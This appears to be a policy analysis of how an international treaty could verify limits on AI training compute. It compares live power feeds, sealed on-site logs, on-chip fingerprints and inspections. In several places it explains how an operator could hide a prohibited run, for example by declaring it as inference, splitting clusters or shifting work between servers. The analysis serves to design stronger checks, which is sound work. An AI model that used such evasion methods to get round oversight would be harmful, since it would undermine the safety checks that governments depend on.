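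Exempting AI clusters from monitoring works only if the limit on training compute is high. A military site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, so exempting it would make a limit of 10^24 meaningless. The same site would need 3.2 years to reach 10^27. To ensure that a run exceeding the 10^24 limit took at least 117 days, a state could exempt only about 100 chips in total.

One compromise would let inspectors count the chips at a sensitive site and check that the connections between them are too slow for large training runs, without measuring what the chips compute. Inspectors would need to enter only occasionally, and the host could cover unrelated equipment. But many military uses of AI also need fast connections, so a defense ministry might object to a limit on connection speed as strongly as to a live feed.

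A right to enter sensitive sites may also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the suspected state can't refuse. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that no state has ever used this right.

### Company methods and schedules

An AI company would worry mainly that rivals could infer from its power use when a training run began, whether it failed and how much computing the company has left for customers. Probes on each chip might reveal more, such as the length of each training step. Network taps could be used to copy the model itself.

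Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that worries about sharing technical information are manageable because most leading US and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry-wide measures. That may be true of general relationships between computing power and performance, but it doesn't apply to an individual company's schedule, which its rivals don't know.

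A stronger reply is to analyse the data on site and send only a summary. This could be one message a day stating whether the monitor found undeclared training. At the hypothetical site, 365 yes-or-no answers would replace the 8,760 readings. The answers would reveal nothing about customer demand or breakdowns unless a breakdown triggered an alarm.

Inspectors would still want the underlying readings when the monitor answered yes, or when they doubted a no. An operator with many false alarms would therefore have to hand over readings often. A treaty could limit each request to a short period around the alarm. The operator would also need to check that the monitor's messages contain nothing beyond the answer, and giving them a fixed length and schedule would leave little room to hide anything else.

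Delaying the release of readings offers weaker protection. If the inspectorate received readings at once but other governments had to wait a year, rivals could not use them to predict the next model release or follow a crisis. They could still learn lasting habits, such as the usual gap between training and release. Delaying delivery to the inspectorate as well would protect the company better but prevent early detection.

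### Measuring how much a check discloses

In 2026 researchers began to quantify how much information a check reveals. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) proposes to have an AI system examine private code inside a protected part of a processor. The outside party can ask questions about the code but never sees it, and the system signs its answers. Capping the number and length of exchanges limits a hostile questioner to extracting about 80 bits of information per session.

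One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. With a limit of 80 bits per session, one session a day for a year would reveal at most 29,200 bits, or 3.65 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size of the hourly power file. Such a limit lets both sides negotiate over a specific number of bits rather than a promise.

However, the number of bits does not measure the harm. Ten bits can identify one of 1,024 values, so a single session could reveal eight settings of a training run to about three digits each. An enemy could learn from one bit whether a military cluster had just changed its work. The limit also depends on the protected processor, which a hostile state could attack.

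Daley reports that another line of work has measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, but he thinks this is far from showing that a whole treaty system could withstand a state. He recommends testing what systems leak when a rival asks repeated questions and combines the answers with other data. A limit on each session would not settle how much leaks, because a rival can plan a year of sessions together.

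Scher lists a related method in which an AI reviews a company's code and reports only findings that matter to the treaty. Inspectors still have to know that the review ran every time it should have and that nobody had tricked the AI reviewer.

A zero-knowledge proof is a more ambitious tool that convinces a checker a statement is true without revealing anything else. An April 2026 article in Lawfare presents zero-knowledge methods as a possible way for the United States and China to check each other's compliance without giving up secrets. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) is more cautious, citing earlier results that show quick checks have limits when a computation relies on an outside source of answers, even when privacy is not required. These limits may matter more for judging whether a model is dangerous than for counting FLOP.

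Older arms-control treaties offer little help in measuring how much unrelated information inspectors learn. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) scored 31 arms-control agreements on six features of verification, including how deep inspectors' access goes and whether inspections are automatic, but the score measures only how intensive the checks are.

### Foreign equipment and remote shutdown

A government may accept the measurement but object to the device, because a foreign sensor inside a data centre could contain a hidden radio, a microphone or a way into the network. If a foreign body could also switch off the chips, it could cut off the computing that hospitals, banks and government offices depend on. The host government would have to trust that nobody would use the switch in a trade dispute or a war.

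China has already raised this objection about chips it imports. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a chip designed to comply with American export controls. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in advanced chips, and said American experts had disclosed that NVIDIA's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. The Chip Security Act, a US bill introduced that May, would have required exported chips to include location verification.

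NVIDIA denied that its chips contain back doors. It argued publicly that hidden controls would give hackers a way in and damage trust in American technology. In December 2025 it announced optional software that lets data-centre owners monitor the power use and condition of their own chips. The software can only read data, so it would avoid part of the Chinese objection, but an owner who wanted to cheat could choose not to install it.

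The H20 dispute concerned features that one country might impose on another's imports. A treaty could instead require the same sensor in both countries and let both inspect it. That would address the complaint that only one side is being watched. It would not address the fear of a hidden back door, because that fear depends on who built the device.

The usual answer to these objections is jointly built sensors. Each side would contribute parts, publish the design and examine random samples before installation. A coil around a power cable is easier to accept than a chip feature because it cannot be used to send the chip commands. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system of network taps that does not depend on a chip both sides must trust. Like the hashing scheme of Cankaya and colleagues, the system leaves the evidence with the inspected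 side.

Joint construction takes time, and the parties may still disagree about a finished device, as the United States and the Soviet Union did for nearly two years over the X-ray scanner at Votkinsk. A state could also accept a good design and swap the device after installation, so inspectors would have to return with seals and tools.

Storing readings on site under joint seal addresses the fear of a live connection. The readings would go into a box that neither side could open alone, and no foreign cable would leave the building. The host could still refuse to unlock the box, much as Iran withheld recordings from the IAEA's cameras, so sealed storage protects the host from spying better than it protects the inspectorate from obstruction. It also delays detection until somebody opens the box, unless the box can send an alarm.

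Remote shutdown is easier to leave out than the sensor, since a sensor can measure a chip without being able to disable it. The host's own staff could cut the power instead. At the largest sites, they would have too little time to consult anyone, so a government that rejects a foreign-controlled shutdown switch would have to order its own officials in advance to act on the inspectorate's alarm. Some would consider this almost as great a loss of control.

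### Data-export laws and neutral readers

Some governments could object that their laws forbid a live feed. China's 2021 Data Security Law bars organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Chinese rules also require a security review before companies export data that the state considers important. European privacy law restricts transfers of personal data, which customers' prompts often contain.

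These laws are a weaker barrier than they appear. A treaty would need domestic legislation anyway, and that legislation could authorise the transfer. Power readings contain no personal data, unlike copies of network traffic. The IAEA's additional protocol already obliges states that adopt it to permit unattended transmission. Still, a reluctant official could cite a law as a respectable reason to delay, so negotiators would need to write the approval into the treaty instead of leaving it to each site.

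Inspectors could also analyse the data inside the country and send out only their conclusions. This would comply with a law on where data is kept, but not satisfy a government that objects to foreign inspectors reading the data at all. China does accept foreign inspectors in its civil nuclear industry. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the IAEA inspects there alongside two Chinese authorities and suggests the arrangement as a precedent for AI.

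A neutral secretariat would receive the full readings and tell other states only whether the host was complying. In principle, this removes the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe, because the rival gets reassurance without learning the host's secrets. But each side has to believe that the secretariat will report cheating and that no government has recruited its staff.

Iraq is the best-known failure. After the 1991 Gulf War the United Nations sent a commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's banned weapons. The CIA penetrated its inspection teams and reportedly used inspections to contact people plotting against Saddam Hussein. Some of the sites inspectors needed to see were palaces where he lived, and the office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. Coe and Vaynman conclude that Iraq obstructed inspectors mainly to protect the regime. American officials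 took the obstruction as evidence of weapons, but Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996.

An AI secretariat could reduce the risk by employing people from both rivals, logging every access to the data and letting the host read the log. It could also delete readings after a fixed period, so that less data would be left for better software to analyze later. None of this would help if a spy had already copied the data, so the safest option is for the secretariat never to receive the detailed readings.

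### States with few chips

For a state with a few hundred AI chips, the complaint is about fairness, because it would have to set up a national authority, admit foreign inspectors and hand over data to a body that the United States and China would probably dominate. In the version of the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, those two governments would read the reports directly. Many governments already resent the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets five states keep their weapons while the others accept full inspections.

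The fair rule would base the monitoring of each site on how quickly it could break the limit. Small clusters could then file quarterly reports, and larger states would host almost all the live feeds. The rule is harder on a state with a single cluster of 1,000 chips, which would need close monitoring despite the state's small share of the world's computing. The treaty could pay for that state's monitoring equipment and give it equal access to the inspectorate's conclusions.

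Foreign companies run many data centres, which also complicates consent to live feeds. If an American company operates a cluster in another country, the host government can consent to a sensor, but the sensor could expose the company's secrets, and Washington may object. A treaty would have to specify whose consent is required.

### Positions of governments and companies

No official statement from the US-China talks has proposed live monitoring of AI chips. Beijing announced the dialogue as an outcome of the May 2026 summit, while Washington at first issued no such statement, according to the Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. Both governments later published similar texts on the September agreement to hold talks and set up an incident channel. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, and the American one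 says "super intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI".

An incident channel is much less intrusive than a sensor because each government decides what to report. However, the rules for the proposed US-China channel were unclear in mid-November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said either side should be able to send prompt warnings, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public account of who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, also describe mistrust between the two countries, including accusations of AI theft.

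The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reports that over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow the automation of AI research through international coordination. The institute recommends using the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. The employees' letter doesn't commit their companies to accept sensors, and supporting verification in general is easier than accepting a probe in one's own data centre.

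Commentators disagree about how far the governments can go. Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding agreements with real force are probably not possible at present. He recommends that each country instead improve safety at home and share selected methods for testing models, treating a binding deal as a bonus. He also warns against letting China trade safety measures for looser chip export controls. On this view, a dispute over live feeds is premature, though he concedes that modest steps may not be enough.

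Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues for a pact that doesn't depend on trust, with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. Such a pact is closer to the purpose of a live feed, but enforceable brakes also raise the fear of outside control most directly. Dong Ting of Tsinghua University argues for evidence over assurances in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026), so the demand for verification comes from the Chinese side too.

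*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), published on 24 November by American, Chinese and other researchers, is the most direct joint treatment so far. It discusses how governments could turn broad goals into claims that others can check, and describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. According to the paper, the methods vary in maturity, and finding arrangements both countries can accept will take more research, testing and contact with public authorities and industry. Neither government has adopted the proposal.

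## Designs that combine declarations with continuous measurement

A government that refuses a live feed might still accept instruments whose readings stay on site. Most of the detailed proposals combine declarations with some kind of instrument. The operator declares which jobs its chips ran, and inspectors check the declaration against the measurements.

### Two ways to lie

An operator that wants to hide a prohibited run can leave it out of the workload declaration or list it as something permitted. Suppose sensors at a site with 100,000 chips show 2 million busy chip-hours in one day, and the operator declared 1.7 million. The 300,000 undeclared chip-hours are slightly more than a 10^24 FLOP run needs, so inspectors can ask the operator to account for them. If the operator instead declares all 2 million and describes the run as customer inference, the totals match, and inspectors have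 to rerun the declared work to expose the lie.

Measurements also help inspectors choose which jobs to rerun. At this site, a hidden run of 10^24 FLOP uses 0.13% of a quarter's chip-hours, so 20 randomly chosen reruns have less than a 3% chance of exposing it. Suppose sensors flagged 1% of the chip-hours as possible training, including the whole hidden run. The run would then make up 13% of the flagged hours, and 20 reruns drawn at random from them would have about a 94% chance of exposing it.

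Baker and colleagues adapted the IAEA's practice of checking separately whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Rerunning declared jobs tests whether their declarations are correct. Comparing totals tests whether the operator declared everything at a known site. Finding undeclared sites requires other methods.

The table compares four designs.

| | Recorded continuously or at random | Delivered at intervals | What prompts faster action | What remains unchecked |
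|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Fingerprints of the model on each chip | Fingerprints, hashes of training records, results of chip inspections | A specific suspicion | Exempt chips and chips without the logging software |
| Baker and colleagues | Sensor readings and samples of network traffic | Workload declarations, staff interviews | Any ambiguous finding | Hidden work smaller than the margin of error |
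| Scher and colleagues | Total chip use at each site | The chip register, every 90 days | A planned run above 10^22 FLOP, or too little assurance | Most inference, and sets of chips too small to register |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Power-grid data, cloud-use patterns, voluntary telemetry | Routine visits to the top tier of sites | An anomaly or a state's request | Which job produced a reading |

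### Fingerprints on the chip

The scheme of saved fingerprints that Shavit published in 2023 is the earliest of these designs.

The chip's built-in software briefly freezes the chip at random moments and copies the part of the model in its memory. The copy goes into the operator's storage, and the chip keeps a hash of it. The timing has to be random, because otherwise the operator could load harmless parameters just before each copy. Each chip does this about once every ten days, so a site with 100,000 chips would save one hash every nine seconds on average.

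The operator also keeps a record of each training run, including its settings, the data in the order it was used and copies of the model saved during training. Inspectors pick chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for tampering and read the stored hashes. The operator must supply the matching training record for each hash. Inspectors then rerun short stretches of training between two saved copies of the model, using a small cluster that both sides trust, and check that they get nearly the same parameters. A security-conscious operator could remove the storage drives and send the server to a neutral site for inspection instead of admitting inspectors.

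A small random sample of chips is enough to catch a large run. Suppose an operator with 100,000 chips uses 4,000 of them to keep training for 30 days after a run has passed the limit, which adds about 10^25 FLOP. Shavit counts only this later period, because an earlier fingerprint could belong to a run that stopped in time. Each of the 4,000 chips has a 95% chance of saving at least one fingerprint in that time. A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 0.04 × 0.95 = 3.8% chance of holding evidence, and the chance that 60 such chips all lack it is 0.962^60, or about 10%. Inspecting 60 of the 100,000 chips would therefore catch the run about 90% of the time.

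Doing the extra computing faster wouldn't help the operator hide it. If the operator added 10^24 FLOP by using all 100,000 chips for 2.8 hours, only about 1.2% of the chips would save a fingerprint, but they would be spread across the whole site. Inspectors would need to check about 200 chips for a 90% chance of finding one. If the operator instead used 386 chips for 30 days to do the same amount of computing, inspectors would need to check about 630.

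The weak step is checking the training records. Researchers have published attacks that defeat earlier versions of the rerun test, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work. One defence is to make the operator log a hash of its data and settings before training starts, when the operator can't yet know what the fingerprints will contain. It is unclear how this would work for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates training data during training. Both versions of the MIRI draft count reinforcement learning as training, so this gap would affect monitoring under either one.

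The logging software also can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit would therefore exempt some chips until better methods exist, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the operator agrees to include.

### Several independent checks

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features inside the chips, network taps, analogue sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They argue that a full version of any one layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to evade all of them. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, together they would catch it 87.5% of the time. Real layers would be less independent, because one government may control the building, the staff and the chip supplier.

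The sensor layer is meant to detect three signs of undeclared work: declared jobs that take longer than they should, chips that use more power than the jobs need, and detailed patterns in the readings that don't fit the jobs. An operator can still hide work by exploiting differences between chips, as Baker and colleagues show with a simplified example. Suppose one server can do either 100 units of job A or 200 of job B, and another can do either 200 of A or 100 of B. The operator declares 100 units of A on the first server and 100 of B on the second. It actually does 200 of B on the first and 200 of A on the second, so half of its output is hidden. Inspectors could counter this by rejecting declarations that assign jobs to servers that are inefficient at them.

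The staff layers need no new hardware. Employees would regularly visit an office that the inspectorate controls, where they could check the parts of the declaration that concern their own work. All visits would be the same length, so the employer couldn't tell who had reported something. Many people work on a large model and could act as witnesses. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta 529 to Llama 3 and Google 1,254 to Gemini. Baker and colleagues warn that a violator could use a small, closely watched team, and that AI may reduce the number of people needed.

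If a finding were ambiguous, the inspectorate would first ask for clarification. It could then rerun more jobs and interview more people at the suspect site, or ask to read the operator's code. In extreme cases it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its clusters during the investigation.

Operators could file workload declarations every few months or every few days. Baker and colleagues estimate that speeding up most checks by a given factor raises their cost by about the same factor. They also doubt that saving a few hours is worthwhile if clarification and political talks take days.

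### Inspectors with the power to keep chips off

Article VII of the MIRI draft relies more on people. Scher and colleagues point out that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant, and that American slaughterhouses can't operate without federal inspectors present.

States would first move their clusters into declared facilities, which might have to be within 12 hours' travel of an international airport so that inspectors could reach them. The central body would then choose the checks for each site, which could include rerunning declared jobs. During a permitted large training run, the central body could also demand copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

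Requiring operators to switch off chips that inspectors can't verify gives operators a reason to keep the instruments running and their declarations accurate. The chips stay off until the checks work, and the inspectorate doesn't have to prove a violation.

The draft also lets the central body vary the checks by site. Data centres that previously trained the most advanced models might face the closest monitoring, while military and intelligence sites might get more automated checks and fewer visits by foreign inspectors. Scher and colleagues think governments would find this more acceptable. But they also think owners could bypass current remote monitoring, so the sites that rivals worry about most could end up with the least trustworthy checks.

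### Alarms before visits

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose a design that starts with measurements. A new organisation would work with industry as the OPCW does and run a monitoring network like the CTBTO's. The network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and any telemetry that operators volunteer. Inspectors would visit a site after an anomaly or at a state's request, and would visit top-tier sites routinely.

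An anomaly in computing activity would automatically trigger a challenge inspection, so no government would have to make an accusation. Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states have historically not requested challenge inspections when a great power protects the suspect.

However, false alarms also trigger inspections. In the simulations by Kimpson and colleagues, the best rule for a site meter produced 3 false alarms in 2,000 days. At that rate, 1,000 sites would trigger about 550 needless inspections a year. That might be manageable, since the IAEA carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year, but real data centres could produce many more false alarms than the simulations did.

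The proposal is only a sketch. An operator who was cheating would not volunteer telemetry, and grid data would not cover a site with its own generators. The proposal also doesn't mention workload declarations, so inspectors responding to an alarm would have no earlier account of the site's workloads to check.

### Sealed logs on site

One compromise is to record everything but keep the readings in a locked box at the data centre. Kimpson's summaries of each chip's current would come to about 78 TB over 90 days for 100,000 chips, which fits on a handful of large hard drives. The system could work like this:

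1. The recorder signs and numbers each block of readings, as it would for a live feed.
2. Every week, the operator loads its list of jobs into the box, and software that both sides have approved compares the list with the readings.
3. The box sends the inspectorate a short message. It gives the number of chip-hours that the software could not match to a declared job, reports any instrument that stopped, and includes a hash of the week's log.
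4. Every 90 days, the inspectors and the operator open the box together, each with their own key, and examine the readings on site.
5. They open it early if the message shows too many unmatched chip-hours, if an instrument has stopped, or if no message arrives.

The weekly message leaves out energy totals, because those would reveal when a month-long training run took place. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors read logs under the owner's supervision, as IAEA inspectors do. The owner could also examine a random sample of the devices for hidden functions.

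A treaty would have to set a deadline for early openings. This could be the 24 hours that the MIRI web draft allows for opening a site to a challenge inspection. If an operator refused, the treaty could require it to power off the chips.

The software would have to match measurements to declarations precisely. A site with 100,000 chips provides 16.8 million chip-hours a week, and a training run of 10^24 FLOP uses 1.7% of them. Even under favourable assumptions, Kimpson and colleagues found that hidden work equal to 5.9% of a chip's capacity could escape an energy check. Comparing energy totals would therefore be too crude to detect such a run, and the software would have to recognise training from the pattern of each chip's current.

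Inspectors also need the original inputs to rerun a job, and those may include customers' private prompts. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing such data adds only about 0.01% to the cost of processing it, but they suggest keeping it briefly, perhaps for days, to reduce the risk of leaks. The inputs would then be gone before a quarterly inspection. With weekly messages, the operator could delete each week's prompts once the inspectorate had cleared that week.

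### Faster reporting for larger clusters

Another compromise is to make large clusters report more often, because they can break the limit sooner. The next table bases the reporting method on how long a cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, using the response times from the earlier comparison of live feeds and declarations. For the weekly method, the table allows seven days between messages, one day for review and two for a council vote and access.

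| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to 10^24 FLOP at the top of the range | Reporting method |
|---|---|---|
| Over 16, up to 77 | 152 days | Quarterly declaration |
| Up to 225 | 52 days | Monthly declaration |
| Up to 1,150 | 10 days | Sealed log with weekly messages |
| Up to 3,600 | 3.2 days | Live feed, then a council vote |
| Above 3,600 | 2.8 hours for 100,000 chips | Live feed, with a power cut agreed in advance |

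A limit of 10^26 FLOP would make each boundary 100 times higher. States that dislike live feeds therefore have a reason to prefer a high limit, while those most worried about dangerous models have a reason to prefer a low one.

Tiers save effort because the inspectorate needs the most expensive monitoring only at the largest sites. They also give operators a reason to split a cluster into smaller sites. Fifty sites with 225 chips each would file declarations only monthly, but together they could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a day if the operator found a way to train across them. A treaty would have to limit the connections between sites, or count all of one operator's chips together. Scher and colleagues propose restricting research into training methods that work outside monitored facilities.

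The boundaries would also need regular revision. If better algorithms led the treaty's officials to cut the limit by two-thirds, each boundary would fall by two-thirds, and the largest cluster that could report quarterly would have 26 chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the head of the central body change the FLOP limits and the size of a registrable cluster immediately if waiting would be a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. The same procedure could apply to reporting tiers.

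### Day 10 of a prohibited run

Suppose a site uses all of its 100,000 H100s for a prohibited run of 10^26 FLOP and describes the work as customer inference in any declaration it has to make. The run takes about 12 days and starts on the first day of both a quarter and a reporting week. It passes the 10^24 FLOP limit in under three hours and is 86% complete by the end of day 10. The table compares what the inspectorate would know if the detectors work as well as they have in tests.

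| | Quarterly filing alone | Live site meter alone | Sealed log with weekly messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received by day 10 | The last register and declaration, from before the run | 3.5 GB of power readings | One message, then access to the box on day 9 |
| What the inspectorate knows | The site has 100,000 chips | Something with the rhythm of training has run since day 1 | Millions of chip-hours did not fit the declared inference, and on which chips |
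| What it still can't tell | Whether the chips are even switched on | Whether this is one large run, many small ones or a similar-looking non-AI program | How much of the flagged work was training, until inspectors finish the reruns |
| First chance to question the operator | About day 150 | Day 2 | Day 8 |
| Progress of the run by then | Finished about 138 days earlier | About 11% | About 70% |
| What else other states could learn | Very little | Demand, breakdowns and spare capacity | Very little, unless the box is opened |

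The quarterly filing would probably expose this run eventually, because the false entry would cover 13% of the quarter's chip-hours. But by then the operator would have had the finished model for more than four months.

The live meter gives by far the earliest warning, but the operator could choose its explanation after hearing the inspectorate's question. For example, it could claim that the site was doing many separate runs of under 10^22 FLOP, which need no report and would each take this site less than 100 seconds. If the operator had to file a list of jobs every day, it would have to give its account before it knew what the inspectorate had noticed.

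With the sealed log, inspectors have a reason to ask questions six days later, but they have much better evidence. They can see which chips were involved and choose jobs to rerun, and the operator has already declared those jobs as inference. By then, however, the operator would have a model trained with about 70 times the permitted computing.

Letting the box send an alarm at any time would remove most of this delay. The inspectorate could then question the operator on day 2 without receiving any detailed readings. The box would need a high alarm threshold, since each false alarm could lead to the box being opened early.

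### Cost, complexity and unfinished hardware

Building verification into the chips would be the most expensive option, because existing chips may not be secure enough and would then have to be replaced. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion, and NVIDIA shipped almost 4 million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. External sensors would avoid replacing chips, but precise checks may need one sensor for every chip, and Epoch AI counts about 20 million frontier chips. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but would leave a larger margin of error, which a large site could use to hide more work.

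Operators would also pay for the chip time lost while saving fingerprints, for storing training records and for the reruns. Shavit expects them to accept a 1% overhead much more readily than a 20% one, and notes that the strictest checks in arms control may have made states less likely to comply.

Combining methods adds parts that can fail. The sealed log needs sensors, signing keys, matching software, two locks and a trusted cluster for reruns, and both governments have to accept every part. Small hardware differences also make otherwise identical training runs diverge, so inspectors have to accept reruns that only nearly match the original, which leaves some room for cheating.

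AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues for a simpler approach, in which inspectors work beside laboratory and data-centre staff, question them and examine the equipment by hand. It argues that such broad access could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved run. This approach could start sooner than any scheme that depends on new chips. But governments would have to accept foreign inspectors inside their most sensitive sites, which sealed logs are meant to avoid, and a small team could still disguise a run as ordinary work.

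*AViD Workshop 2026* reports that many of these methods are not ready for use at scale. This could delay a treaty, because whether an agreement is politically feasible can depend on whether states can verify it, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025).

### Clusters that nobody declared

A sensor at a registered site records nothing about chips elsewhere. Shavit would therefore track every new chip from the factory to its final owner and keep a directory of owners. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make suitable chips, so governments could watch production fairly closely. The directory would still miss many chips sold before tracking began, and Shavit accepts that the system could not detect runs small enough to be done on those chips.

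Baker and colleagues would also use whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and checks of building plans for hidden rooms, which the IAEA already carries out at nuclear sites. These methods don't need sensors, but their success rate is hard to estimate.

Stricter monitoring could lead operators to leave more chips unregistered to avoid expensive checks at registered sites.
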